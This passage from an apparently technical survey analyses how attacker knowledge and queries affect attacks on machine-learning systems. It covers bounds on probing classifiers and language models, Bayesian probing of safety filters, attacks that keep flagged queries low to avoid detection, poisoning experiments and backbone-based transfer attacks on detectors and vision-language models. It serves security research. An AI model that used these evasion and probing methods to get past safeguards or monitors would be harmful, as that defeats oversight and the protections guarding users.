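Głuch and Urbanke describe the result in terms of the entropy, or unpredictability, of the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes from one label to another. Entropy is high if training could have put the boundary in many different places that call for different alterations. The bound on the number of queries grows slowly. If no rule works against more than one in a million of the possible models, an attacker who accepts a 1% probability of failure might still need only 20 queries. The bound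 guarantees that the attacker needs about 1,000 queries only if no rule works against more than about 1 in 10³⁰¹ of the possible models.

For some simple learning methods s really is that small:

| Method and task | Queries needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, two parallel lines of points | At least proportional to the number of training examples | Proof |
| Quadratic neural network, two concentric spheres in d dimensions | At least proportional to d, and probably at most to d² | Proof for a simplified version of the lower bound |
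| Linear classifier, two parallel lines of points | A number that doesn't grow with the training data | Informal argument |

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Its boundary in any one place depends only on the examples nearby, so an attacker who explores one stretch learns almost nothing about the rest. The bound for this classifier applies to an attacker who wants to get close to white-box performance, not just halfway to it. A linear classifier's boundary on this task, by contrast, is a straight line, so two points determine all of it. The quadratic network's boundary is an ellipsoid, which can be described completely with about d² numbers.

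Accuracy can also help the defender. If a model's few errors could fall almost anywhere, depending on the training sample, the attacker has to search for them. In that case, if the error rate under white-box attack stays the same, cutting the ordinary error rate to a tenth raises the lower bound on the number of queries by log₂ 10, or about 3.3. Głuch and Urbanke also describe a way to add randomness to any classifier while at most doubling its error rate. The attacker then needs a number of queries at least proportional to D/(ε√d), where D is the distance between the classes, ε is the size of the attacker's alterations and d is the number of features. With 10,000 features, this protects only against alterations much smaller than a hundredth of the distance between the classes. None of these results covers a large network trained on real images.

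For language models, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, base a bound on how much each response gives away. They measure the leak by mutual information, I, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the attacker's question, in bits. If a secret is equally likely to be any of K possibilities, and the attacker accepts a probability ε of getting it wrong, the number of queries is at least

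( (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1 ) ÷ I

For a secret of 100 bits, a 1% probability of error and a leak of 2 bits per query, this gives 49 queries.

Their main formula, log₂(1/ε) ÷ I, is simpler but is not always a lower bound. A response that settles a yes-or-no question leaks one bit and leaves no error, yet the formula requires seven queries to bring the error down to 1%. The measurements are better evidence. Across seven language models, the number of queries needed by attacks that adjusted to each response was roughly inversely proportional to the estimated leak. These attacks needed about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the model's answers, but a few dozen when the attacker also saw its reasoning.

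### What one probe reveals

The two-filter example shows how an attacker can use a single response. Suppose that the attacker thinks A and B equally likely, and can make one trial attempt, or probe, before the attempt that counts. A probe with attack a succeeds 90% of the time against filter A and 20% of the time against filter B, so its overall chance of success is 55%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of filter A after the probe is

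- after a success: (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ 0.55 = 0.818
- after a failure: (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ 0.45 = 0.111

After a success, the attacker should use attack a again, which now works with probability 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.818 = 0.773. After a failure, the attacker should switch to attack b, which works with probability 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.111 = 0.822. The average probability of success across the two cases is 0.55 × 0.773 + 0.45 × 0.822 = 0.795.

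One probe therefore raises the success rate on the next attempt from 55% to 79.5%, which recovers 70% of the 35 percentage points that the attacker lost by not knowing the filter. A failed probe is more useful than a successful one, because failure is eight times as likely with B as with A, while success is only 4.5 times as likely with A as with B.

Further probes add less:

| Probes with attack a | Chance of picking the wrong filter | Success on the next attempt |
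|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% |
| 1 | 15% | 79.5% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 82% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 87.7% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 89.7% |

The attacker in this example knows both filters' success rates in advance and only has to learn which filter is running. An attacker who also had to discover how the filters behave would need many more queries. The attacker also benefits from the filter staying the same throughout. If the defender tossed a new coin for every input, the attacker would learn nothing from a probe about the next draw, and their success rate would stay at 55%.

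### When a failed query costs more

Counting queries treats them all alike, which suits an attacker who pays a fixed fee for each. It doesn't suit one whose failures attract attention. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that many security systems exist to catch bad inputs, and that an input they flag can lead to a suspended account or a blocked address. They propose measuring the cost of an attack as

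cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the system flags, c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. When they ran existing attacks on an image classifier, between 50% and 84% of the queries were of the kind that a security system would flag.

The loss from being flagged can make probing a bad idea. In the two-filter example, the system flags 45% of probes, and a probe raises the next attempt's chance of success by 24.5 percentage points. If the probe gains nothing in itself, it is worth making only if the attacker's loss from being flagged is less than 0.245 ÷ 0.45 = 54% of the value of a successful attack. The loss may well be larger if the operator closes an account at the first flagged input, and the attacker then does better to make one attempt, with a 55% chance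 of success, and stop.

Attackers can set off fewer flags by sending queries they expect to pass, but they learn less from each query. A query with an even chance of being flagged provides one bit of information, or two bits per flag. A query with a 1% chance provides only 0.08 bits, or eight bits per flag. The cautious attacker therefore needs about 12 times as many queries to learn the same amount, but sets off a quarter as many flags.

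Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks along these lines and cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Some of the redesigned attacks used only moderately more unflagged queries. The one that drew the fewest flags under one measure of image change used 350 to 1,400 times as many, which would be worthwhile only if a flagged query were about 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one.

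Unflagged queries can also limit an attacker when there are many of them. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, consider a social network that allows each account 2,400 posts a day and suspends it after ten violations. An attack with 100 flagged queries and a million unflagged ones would lose ten accounts to suspension. If the attacker opened a new account on reaching each daily limit, the unflagged queries would use up about 400 more. Salmani and colleagues therefore let the weight of a flagged query relative to an unflagged one take any value. They found that attacks designed for a given ratio reduced the weighted total of queries by up to 40% compared with earlier attacks.

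The operator can make query-based attacks harder by keeping a record of users' queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner observe in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that earlier work assumed a defence must judge each input separately. An operator who hosts the model can also examine past queries, where a series of probes may stand out even if no single one does.

### A secret that using gives away

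So far the defender's secret has been a fixed fact that leaks through the system's responses. When a defender makes decisions based on a secret, the decisions themselves also reveal it. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out the theory of this problem in the early 1960s, in reports for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to *On Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information and Asymptotically Bounded Values* (Sandomirskiy, 2015), they wanted to model repeated disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which each move could reveal information to the other side.

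In the basic model, one of several zero-sum games is picked at random according to known odds, and only one player learns which it is. The two players then play that game repeatedly. Both see each other's moves, but the uninformed player doesn't see the payoffs. *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* (Li and Shamma, 2017) applies the model to a system administrator who knows the state of a network and an intruder who does not. Hidden payoffs are realistic in some attacks. For example, someone jamming a wireless network may see which channel it uses but not how much data gets through.

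The standard example fits a small security problem. A target has two entrances and a detector that works at only one of them. The defender knows which, and the attacker thinks both equally likely. In each round the defender guards one entrance and the attacker tries one. The defender blocks the attack, for a payoff of 1, only if both choose the entrance with the working detector:

| | Detector works at 1, attacker tries 1 | Detector works at 1, attacker tries 2 | Detector works at 2, attacker tries 1 | Detector works at 2, attacker tries 2 |
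|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender guards 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defender guards 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If there is only one round, the defender should guard the entrance where the detector works. The attacker has to guess, so the defender blocks half of all attacks. A defender who didn't know where the detector worked would have to pick an entrance at random and would block only a quarter.

Over many rounds, a defender who uses the secret every time does badly, because the attacker sees which entrance the defender guards in the first round and tries the other one from then on. Over 100 rounds, this defender expects to block half an attack in total. A defender who ignores the secret and tosses a coin in each round reveals nothing and expects to block 25. Ignoring the secret for 99 rounds and using it in the last raises the expected total to 25.25. As the number of rounds grows, the best possible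 average falls to one quarter of an attack blocked per round, which the defender could achieve without the secret.

The attacker's ignorance still protects the target. An attacker who knew where the detector worked would try the other entrance and always succeed. One who doesn't know succeeds half the time in a single round and three quarters of the time in the long run, so repetition halves that protection.

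### The concavification theorem

Aumann and Maschler's theorem gives the long-run average for any game of this kind. Let p be the probability that the uninformed player assigns to the first state, which in the example is that the detector works at entrance 1. Let u(p) be the value of a single round if neither player knows the state. In the example, a defender who guards entrance 1 with probability 1 − p blocks a share p(1 − p) of attacks whichever entrance the attacker tries, and the attacker can prevent the defender from blocking more. So u(p) = p(1 − p), which is one quarter when p is one half.

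The concavification of u, written Cav u, is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. Its graph is like a string stretched tightly over the graph of u. The theorem says that, with finitely many states and moves, the value of N rounds is

V_N(p) = N × Cav u(p) + an error of at most a constant times √N

The average per round therefore approaches Cav u(p), and any extra benefit from the secret shrinks at least as fast as 1 ÷ √N.

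The defender can achieve Cav u(p) by revealing a chosen amount of information at the start and then ignoring the secret. This moves the attacker's belief from p to one of two other values. These values must average to p, so the defender can reach any point on a straight line between two points of the graph of u.

The defender can't get more than Cav u(p) per round in the long run because they have a limited amount of information to reveal. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) explains this through the attacker's belief. However the defender plays, the expected value of the attacker's next belief equals the current one, and any sequence of probabilities with this property eventually settles down. After that, the defender's moves reveal nothing more, and each round is worth u at the final belief. Averaged over the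 possible final beliefs, this is at most Cav u(p).

In the example with the two entrances, u is already concave, so Cav u is the same as u and the defender should reveal nothing. If the 1s in the table become −1s, the defender loses whenever both sides choose the marked entrance. Then u(p) = −p(1 − p), and Cav u is zero. The defender should now avoid the marked entrance every time, which reveals the secret immediately but means the defender never loses anything.

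Sometimes it is best to reveal part of the secret. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues take up another of Aumann and Maschler's examples:

| | State 1, attacker L | State 1, attacker R | State 2, attacker L | State 2, attacker R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender T | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Defender B | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

When the two states are equally likely, a defender who reveals nothing averages 0. One who always reveals the state averages 2/3 in state 1 and −2/3 in state 2, which is also 0 overall. The defender can do better by revealing the state only when it is state 1 and a coin toss lands heads. A quarter of the time, the attacker learns that the state is 1, and the defender averages 2/3. The rest of the time, the attacker thinks state 1 has a probability of 1/3, and the defender averages u(1/3) = 0. The overall average is 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6, which equals Cav u at these odds.

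In some games, the total benefit of a secret stays limited no matter how long play continues. Sandomirskiy describes a financial market model where an insider knows what an asset is worth. If prices can change by any amount, the insider's total profit over N rounds grows in proportion to √N, because the insider can reveal information in tiny portions. If prices have to move in whole units of currency, the total profit never exceeds a fixed limit, because every profitable trade reveals a sizeable part of the secret.

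### Fixed defences, limited feedback and rotation

An attacker who probes an AI system usually sees something different from what the basic model assumes. They may not see the defender's moves, but they often see whether the attack worked. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (Perchet, 2018) proves the theorem for an uninformed player who receives only random signals. In this version, u(p) becomes the value of a round in which the defender may use only strategies that produce the same signals in every state the attacker still thinks possible.

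If the attacker in the entrance example sees nothing, every strategy meets this condition. The defender can then use the secret in every round and block half of all attacks indefinitely. Hiding the defender's moves and the results is therefore worth as much in the long run as the secret is in a single round.

A fixed filter that reveals its results is at the other extreme. Filter A stops attack a 10% of the time and filter B stops it 80% of the time, and the defender cannot make them look the same without changing how they work. The defender therefore has no strategy that hides the state, except in the trivial case where the attacker already knows it. Cav u is then the straight line between the two cases where the attacker is certain, and in both the defender blocks only 10% of attacks. The attacker's long-run success rate is therefore 90%, the same as if the attacker had known the filter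 from the start. Secrecy only delays attackers who can freely probe a fixed defence, and in this example ten probes remove nearly all of secrecy's benefit.

The defender can respond by changing the secret. Bressaud and Quas (2014), in *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information*, study the game with the two entrances when the state can change between rounds. It stays the same with probability r and switches otherwise, and only the defender sees the changes. For r between 1/2 and 2/3, the long-run share of attacks that the defender blocks is

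r ÷ (4r − 1)

| Probability that the state stays the same | Attacks blocked in the long run |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (a fresh draw every round) | 50% |
| 0.6 | 43% |
| 2/3 | 40% |
| 1 (never changes) | 25% |

The formula no longer applies when r is above 2/3. Bressaud and Quas show that the defender's strategy behind it remains optimal up to about r = 0.719 but stops being optimal somewhere below 0.733. Rotation can preserve part of a secret's value even when the defender doesn't redraw it every time. With the two filters, for example, if the filter stays the same with probability 2/3 after each attempt, one probe raises the success rate on the next attempt to 63% instead of 79.5%.

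All these long-run figures are averages over many attempts, so they describe a spammer's results better than those of an attacker who needs to get through only once. Even the best figure in the table is poor protection against the second kind of attacker. If the defender has an independent 50% chance of blocking each attempt, the attacker has an 87.5% chance of getting through at least once in three attempts. Endless games can also be harder to analyse when they are scored in other ways. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) notes that a game with one informed player always has a value when the payoff is the long-run average, but may not have one under other rules.

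## Experiments that vary how much the attacker knows

Theory can set a limit on how much ignorance reduces an attacker's success, but the actual reduction depends on the target and the attack, so researchers have to measure it. The most direct method is to keep the target and the attack the same, change only what the attacker knows, and compare success rates. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) reports an early systematic test of this kind for both evasion and poisoning.

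### The FAIL model

Their model describes an attacker on four dimensions, whose initials spell its name:

- Features: the properties of an input that the attacker knows the target uses, such as the permissions an app requests.
- Algorithm: what the attacker knows about the learning method, including the architecture and parameters.
- Instances: the training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: the features the attacker can change.

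Unlike the first three dimensions, which describe what the attacker knows, leverage describes what the attacker can control. An attacker may know that a malware detector uses a program's reputation score but be unable to change it. Earlier studies of transfer often varied only the algorithm, although companies that sell malware detectors tend to keep the features secret rather than the algorithm.

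Each test limits one dimension and leaves the others unchanged. The attacker trains a surrogate model with whatever is available. Suciu and colleagues recorded the attack's success rate on both the surrogate and the target, and the difference shows how badly attackers would misjudge their chances.

### Missing knowledge in evasion attacks

The target in the evasion tests was a small neural network that reads handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. The attacker had to make it read each digit as one particular wrong digit. Each test consisted of 100 attacks:

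| Attacker's position | Success on attacker's own model | Success on target |
|---|---|---|
| Knows everything | 80% | 80% |
| Sees 62% of the pixels | 86% | 7% |
| Sees 32% of the pixels | 67% | 3% |
| Surrogate has one hidden layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| Surrogate has half as many neurons in some layers | 82% | 20% |
| Has 70% of the training images | 93% | 18% |
| Has 80% of the training images, plus similar ones | 90% to 96% | 18% to 19% |
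| Can change 62% of the pixels | 80% | 80% |
| Can change 41% of the pixels | 80% | 34% |
| Can change 18% of the pixels | 80% | 4% |

The paper reports hiding 32% and 62% of the image, but these are the shares that remain visible after cropping borders of six and three pixels, respectively.

Missing features lowered the success rate most, but every gap in knowledge cut it from 80% to 20% or less. One reason is that an attacker who lacks any of this information has to train a separate model, and so also lacks the target's exact parameters. The tests therefore can't separate the effect of missing a fifth of the training images from the effect of not having the target model. The second effect is probably much larger, since attackers with more images did hardly any better than those with fewer.

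The attackers would also have greatly overestimated their success if they had judged it by the surrogate. The one who saw 62% of the pixels succeeded 86% of the time on the surrogate but 7% of the time on the target.

Lacking the training data does not always lower the success rate to 19%. In earlier work with the same attack, success stayed above 80%. Suciu and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier attacker's method of generating training images, which made the surrogate a closer copy of the target.

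### Missing knowledge in poisoning attacks

In the poisoning tests, the attacker added altered examples to the training data so that the target would misclassify one chosen input but otherwise work normally. One target was a neural network that classifies small photographs. The other was Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps that adds up weights for 545,333 possible features. The rates below count only attacks that worked on the surrogate first, because the attacker would not have launched the others:

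| Attacker's position | Image classifier | Malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| Knows everything | 70% | 50% |
| Knows about two thirds of the features | 71% | 12% |
| Knows fewer features (39% and 20%) | 63% | 3% |
| Uses a different architecture, training method or settings | 65% to 67% | 33% to 35% |
| Has part of the training data (70% and 10%) | 68% | 27% |
| Has similar data in place of some or all of the training data | 62% to 69% | 21% to 29% |
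| Can change only some features | 70% to 78% | 32% |

Hiding the features from the attacker protected the malware detector far better than hiding anything else. An attacker who knew 60% of the features succeeded 12% of the time, while one who had 10% of the training data succeeded 27% of the time. This supports the industry's practice of keeping features secret, at least for simple detectors like this one.

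Secrecy barely protected the image classifier. The hidden pixels were again at the border, which may contain little information about what a photograph shows, so this was a weak test of hiding features. The other gaps in knowledge also made little difference. With about 100 attacks per test, chance could easily move a rate of 70% by five points in either direction, and most results for this target are within that range.

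The attacker sometimes seemed to do better with less knowledge. If the attacker had launched every attack, including those that failed on the surrogate, the success rate would have been 76% with 70% of the training data and 74% with all of it. Suciu and colleagues take this to mean that success may not always rise with knowledge. But extra data cannot hurt an attacker who uses it well, so the difference must come from chance or from a weakness in the attack.

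The attacker's control sometimes mattered more than its knowledge. Suciu and colleagues also poisoned a system that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach, this time with a fully informed attacker. The attack succeeded 63% of the time in one scenario but only 5% in another where the attacker could influence fewer features. A low success rate is therefore evidence for the value of secrecy only if the attackers being compared can change the same things.

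Each of these tests hides one kind of knowledge from an attacker who knows everything else, so they don't show how much that knowledge would help an attacker who knows nothing else.

### What published attacks achieved

Fenaux and Kerschbaum's *SoK*, which describes knowledge as a set of oracles, collects results from many papers on attacks against image classifiers and sorts them by what each attacker knew. An attack in this comparison succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, which is an easier goal than the particular wrong digit in the FAIL tests.

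On undefended models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an attack that saw only labels succeeded 99.5% of the time and one that saw scores succeeded 98.5% of the time. Four other methods appear both as white-box attacks, with the target's parameters, and as transfer attacks, with surrogates trained using the target's training data and methods:

| Method | With the target's parameters | By transfer | Difference in percentage points |
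|---|---|---|---|
| BIA | 97.8% | 93.5% | 4 |
| ATA | 100% | 79.7% | 20 |
| LGV | 97.1% | 72.4% | 25 |
| SSAH | 98.6% | 19.1% | 79 |

The paper's summary gives the white-box rate for SSAH as 95.6%, but its detailed results give 98.6%, which is consistent with the relative score the paper reports.

These figures show that an attacker who can query an undefended model hardly needs to know anything else about it. They are much less useful for estimating how much a given piece of knowledge helps. The attack that used only labels did better than three of the four that used parameters, even though parameters count as more knowledge than labels, so the attacks must also differ in something besides the attacker's knowledge.

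The attackers differed in how much they could change an image. BIA could change each pixel by up to 10/256 of its range and SSAH by up to 8/256, while ATA could change 1,024 pixels completely. The LGV paper does not state its limit. The attacker who saw only labels had a limit on the total size of the change. A success rate of 80% under one limit is therefore not directly comparable with 93% under another.

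The target models also differ. LGV's transfer rate was 90% against one architecture and 45% against another, so the choice of target can matter more than most of the differences in the table. SSAH's 19% comes from a single architecture. In another paper, a model with that architecture misclassified 30% of unaltered images, so the 19% probably counts only images that the model originally classified correctly, or comes from a better model.

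Only one attack in the compilation has results for defended ImageNet models. It had white-box access and succeeded 68.5% of the time on average. Those models already got 39% of unaltered images wrong, so the attack added about 29 percentage points. None of the transfer attacks has a result for defended models, so Fenaux and Kerschbaum could not tell whether transfer attacks do nearly as well as white-box attacks on those models too.

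Both kinds of attacker had almost identical success rates against defended models trained on CIFAR-10, the set of smaller images that Pinot and colleagues used. Two white-box attacks succeeded about 42% of the time. The transfer attack by Bose and colleagues averaged 42.5% over five models (the paper prints 47.5%, which doesn't match its five individual figures). The attackers faced different models, so the similar averages don't show that knowing the parameters is useless. The transfer attack succeeded only 22% of the time against the hardest of its five models, while the white-box attacks succeeded at least 34% of the time against each of their twelve.

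### Simulated intruders

A simulation avoids these problems because the researcher controls everything except chance. *Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and colleagues, 2022) models an intruder who takes over one computer per move. Each move sets off an alert with probability p, and unrelated activity sets one off with probability q. The defender shuts the network down once the number of alerts reaches a threshold that depends on p and q. The intruder scores the number of computers taken if they leave before the shutdown, and nothing otherwise.

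The simulation covered 400 combinations of p and q, with a million trials of each:

| What the intruder knows | Average score | Average score in the most favourable combination |
|---|---|---|
| Alert probabilities and the current number of alerts | 9.47 | 113.1 |
| Alert probabilities only | 3.82 | 72.1 |
| Neither, but has ten attempts to learn | 2.38 | 16.3 |

An intruder who knows the probabilities recovers only about a fifth of the 7.1 points that the least informed intruder loses. The rest comes from seeing the alerts accumulate. Without reconnaissance or practice attempts, the least informed intruder would have no sensible way to decide when to leave.

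But the simulation exaggerates how much ignorance hurts intruders, because those who can't see the alerts follow a poor rule. The formula they use to decide how many moves to make counts only the moves that set off no alert. Suppose that p is 10% and q is 90%, which puts the threshold at nine alerts. Since each move adds at most one alert, an intruder who knows these probabilities could safely take eight computers and leave, but the formula gives 0.9 moves, so the intruder leaves after one. Intruders who knew only the probabilities escaped 98% of the time on average, another sign that they often left too early.

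*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* examines when an intruder's knowledge matters. It represents a system as an attack graph, a map of the steps that lead from one weakness to the next and eventually to something valuable. The defender places a few detectors, and the study compares intruders who have full, probabilistic or no knowledge of where the detectors are.

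For the MiR100, a warehouse robot, the best placement and the intruder's chance of success were the same in all three cases. Many starting points on its graph have only one feasible route to a given goal, so an intruder who knows where the detectors are has few other options. The results did differ between cases for Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application with four largely independent lines of attack and several routes within each.

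A small example from the same study shows why knowledge is valuable to an attacker who can choose between routes. An intruder succeeds 80% of the time on either of two short routes if it is unguarded, and 35% of the time on a long route. The defender has one detector. An intruder who sees it on one short route takes the other and succeeds 80% of the time. If the defender instead tosses a coin to decide which short route to guard, and the intruder cannot see the result, the intruder succeeds 40% of the time on either short route.

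The first study's target is an abstract computer network, and the second study's targets are maps of weaknesses in robots and a web application. Because neither study attacked an AI system, their numbers don't measure how often an attack on a model would succeed. The result about routes is more general. As with the two filters, secrecy helps only if it affects the attacker's choice.

### Why a low success rate may mislead

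An experiment measures how well one attack works with given knowledge. A better attack may be possible with the same knowledge, so the measured success rate is only a lower limit on what such an attacker could achieve. In the two-filter example, the informed attacker succeeds 90% of the time, and the uninformed attacker can succeed 55% of the time by using attack a or b, a difference of 35 percentage points. If a researcher tested the uninformed attacker with a third attack that succeeds 30% of the time against either filter, the measured difference would be 60 points, which overstates the effect of the missing knowledge.

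Even white-box attacks vary widely in strength. Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared three of them on what was probably the same defended CIFAR-10 model, which misclassified 15% of unaltered images. SSAH raised the error rate to 21%, and the other two raised it to 47%. The stronger attacks also used knowledge of the loss function used in training, but Fenaux and Kerschbaum doubt that this explains the gap. If SSAH had been the only white-box attack tested, the model would have looked far safer than it was.

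The success of a transfer attack also depends on the surrogate. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies the target's inherent vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity as the two main influences on transfer. Attackers with identical knowledge can choose surrogates of different complexity, so a poor result may be due to the choice of surrogate.

Better methods can also make up for missing knowledge. Google's commercial image classifier returned scores for only a few likely labels, which made it hard to force a particular wrong answer. *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (labsix, 2017) reports a new method that succeeded despite the missing scores and needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier approaches. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that refusing plainly harmful requests does not make a language model robust to prompts that attackers have refined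 to get around its safeguards.

A high success rate is therefore easier to interpret than a low one. If an uninformed attacker succeeds 90% of the time, secrecy is not protecting that target against that attack, and a better attack could only strengthen the conclusion. If the attacker succeeds 5% of the time, the secret may be protecting the target or the attack may be weak. To tell which, researchers need to test a strategy designed for an uninformed attacker. The evasion attacker in the FAIL tests prepared each attack on a single surrogate, as if it were the target. Arce and colleagues' gray-box attacker would have averaged over many possible targets, and Bose and colleagues' attacker would have prepared for the hardest of them. The 3% to 20% success rates in the evasion tests are for attackers who ignore their uncertainty, and those who plan for it may do better.

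## Experiments in which the attacker knows a single component

In the FAIL tests, the attacker knew everything except one kind of information. In more recent experiments, the attacker knows one component in full, but most of the rest is hidden.

This kind of partial knowledge is common because developers seldom build a system from scratch. Training a large image model takes a lot of data and computing power, so developers often download a pretrained one. This part, called the backbone, turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The developer then adds a small head, which turns the features into an answer, and trains it for the task. An attacker can download the same backbone, but the head stays private.

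Keeping the choice of backbone secret may not protect a system for long. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021) describes how an attacker can send queries to a target to identify the public model it was built on, even if the target returns only its top label and the attacker knows nothing about the target's training data.

### Detectors of AI-generated images

In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors that classify images as real or AI-generated. Each detector had a frozen backbone, meaning its developer left the downloaded parameters unchanged and trained only the head. The backbones were CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and two other public models, Swin and DINOv2.

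The main attack trains a substitute for the hidden head, using real and generated images, and then alters an image so that its features resemble those of the opposite class. It can change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. The success rates count only images that the detector originally classified correctly:

| What the attack uses | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole detector | 100% | 100% | 62% |
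| The backbone and a substitute head | 100% | 99% | 56% |
| The backbone and a simpler substitute | 83% | 84% | 49% |
| The backbone alone | 50% | 51% | 28% |

The attack in the last row comes from *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025). It moves an image's features as far as possible from where they started, in any direction. A large move doesn't necessarily cross the boundary between "real" and "generated", which may be why this attack works only half as often as the main one. A researcher who tested only this attack would have greatly overestimated how much protection hiding the head provides.

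The main attack's near-perfect results depend on more than the backbone, however. In those tests the attacker also had the detector's training images and knew its augmentation, the random cropping, blurring and other changes that developers make to training images. Musso and colleagues removed this knowledge in stages for the CLIP detector:

| What the attacker lacks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The number of layers in the head | 98% to 100% |
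| All but 200 of the 20,000 training images | 98.5% |
| The augmentation | 98.5% |
| All but 200 training images, and the augmentation | 96% |
| The training images (uses others instead) | 85% |
| The training images and the augmentation | 70% |

The last row is the fairest estimate of what this attack achieves when the attacker knows only the backbone. Knowing the augmentation adds 15 percentage points if the attacker lacks the training images but only 1.5 points if the attacker has them, so having either piece of information makes the other less useful.

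Musso and colleagues also tried attacks prepared on a different backbone from the target's. Attacks prepared on CLIP succeeded about 56% of the time against Swin, and those prepared on Swin succeeded about as often against CLIP. Neither succeeded more than 10% of the time against DINOv2. Attacks prepared on DINOv2 succeeded 31% of the time against CLIP and 28% against Swin.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much knowing the backbone helps the attacker. Suppose a detector is equally likely to use any of the three backbones, and the attacker has the training images. An attacker who doesn't know the backbone does best to prepare for CLIP or Swin, and succeeds about 55% of the time on average. Knowing the backbone raises this to 85%, and knowing the whole detector raises it only to 87%. Not knowing the backbone therefore accounts for about 30 of the 32 percentage points the attacker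 loses through incomplete knowledge. An attack designed to work on all three backbones might reduce that loss.

The 62% success rate against DINOv2 may also understate how often a fully informed attacker could succeed. Musso and colleagues attribute the low rate to the stability of DINOv2's features, but their attacks ran for only 14 steps.

### How much fine-tuning protects

Many developers fine-tune the backbone instead of freezing it. They continue training its parameters on their own data, so the attacker's copy no longer matches the target's. Arakelyan and colleagues studied this by training 352 image classifiers from 21 public backbones. The classifiers differed in whether training changed the whole model or only the new layers (the head), whether the head had one layer or three, and which of four datasets was used. Each classifier served in turn as the target, with others from the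 same backbone as surrogates, for about 20,000 comparisons.

Surrogates worked worst when the attacker and the developer had retrained different proportions of their models. A different dataset mattered less, and a different number of layers mattered least. Surrogates did nearly as well as white-box attacks against targets with a frozen backbone, but they did much worse against fully retrained targets, almost regardless of what else the attacker knew. The protection therefore comes mainly from changing the parameters, since an attacker who learns that the developer retrained the whole model still doesn't know the new parameters.

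The attack that used only the backbone did better than almost all the surrogates. Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that having the backbone's parameters helps an attacker about as much as knowing everything about how the developer tuned the model. To test this, they compared the backbone attack with surrogates that matched the target in every respect except batch size, a training setting. But those surrogates came from the same backbone as the target, so the comparison is between an attacker who has only the backbone and one who also has the tuning details. It suggests that the details add little once the attacker has the backbone, but it doesn't show how much they would help without it.

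Two other features of the study may make the backbone attack look stronger than it is. The black-box attack it outperformed had only ten queries per image, while Arakelyan and colleagues note that such attacks normally use 1,000 to 100,000. Their measure of transfer also counts images that the target would have misclassified anyway, so poor classifiers may account for some of the highest rates. For some backbones, the average rate was about 25% on a set of flower photographs but 99% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

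*Security of Deep Learning Methodologies*, a 2019 survey, identified the main condition for these attacks, which is that the attacker knows the original model and the target's version of it has not changed much. The survey reports that a backbone stays close to the original even after full retraining. The newer results suggest that this similarity is often not enough, at least for simple attacks. Fine-tuning usually changes the earliest layers least, so attacks on those layers might survive it better.

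### The vision encoder of a vision-language model

Vision-language models answer questions about images. A vision encoder turns the image into features, a connector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *PA-Attack* that most such systems pair a shared encoder, such as CLIP, with different language models. Jain and colleagues add that encoders can inherit weaknesses from the models they come from.

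In an earlier study, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, altered images using only the encoder. The attacker didn't know the connector, the language model or the question. Three models took part, two versions of LLaVA-1.5 and one of OpenFlamingo, and the attack could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range. The scores below are averages over the three models:

| Task | Score before | Score after | Fall |
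|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning (COCO) | 104.8 | 5.8 | 94.5% |
| Captioning (Flickr30k) | 71.6 | 5.1 | 92.9% |
| Questions about text in images (TextVQA) | 33.3 | 8.1 | 75.7% |
| General questions (VQAv2) | 66.2 | 36.3 | 45.2% |
| Whether an object is present (POPE) | 78.1 | 49.0 | 37.3% |

These figures are falls in test scores, not attack success rates. A 94.5% fall in a captioning score means that the captions had little in common with the ones written by people.

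The best comparison with full knowledge comes from the smaller LLaVA model. A white-box attack that combined several methods cut its COCO score from 115.5 to 3.1, while the encoder-only attack cut it to 7.1, or 96% of the same reduction. On TextVQA, the white-box attack cut the score from 37.1 to zero and the encoder-only attack cut it to 10.1, or 73% of the reduction. Knowing only the encoder was therefore nearly enough to ruin captions, but less so for answers. With the same knowledge, the 2026 attack reduced scores by an average of 75.1% across the five tasks, compared with 68.4% for the earlier attack.

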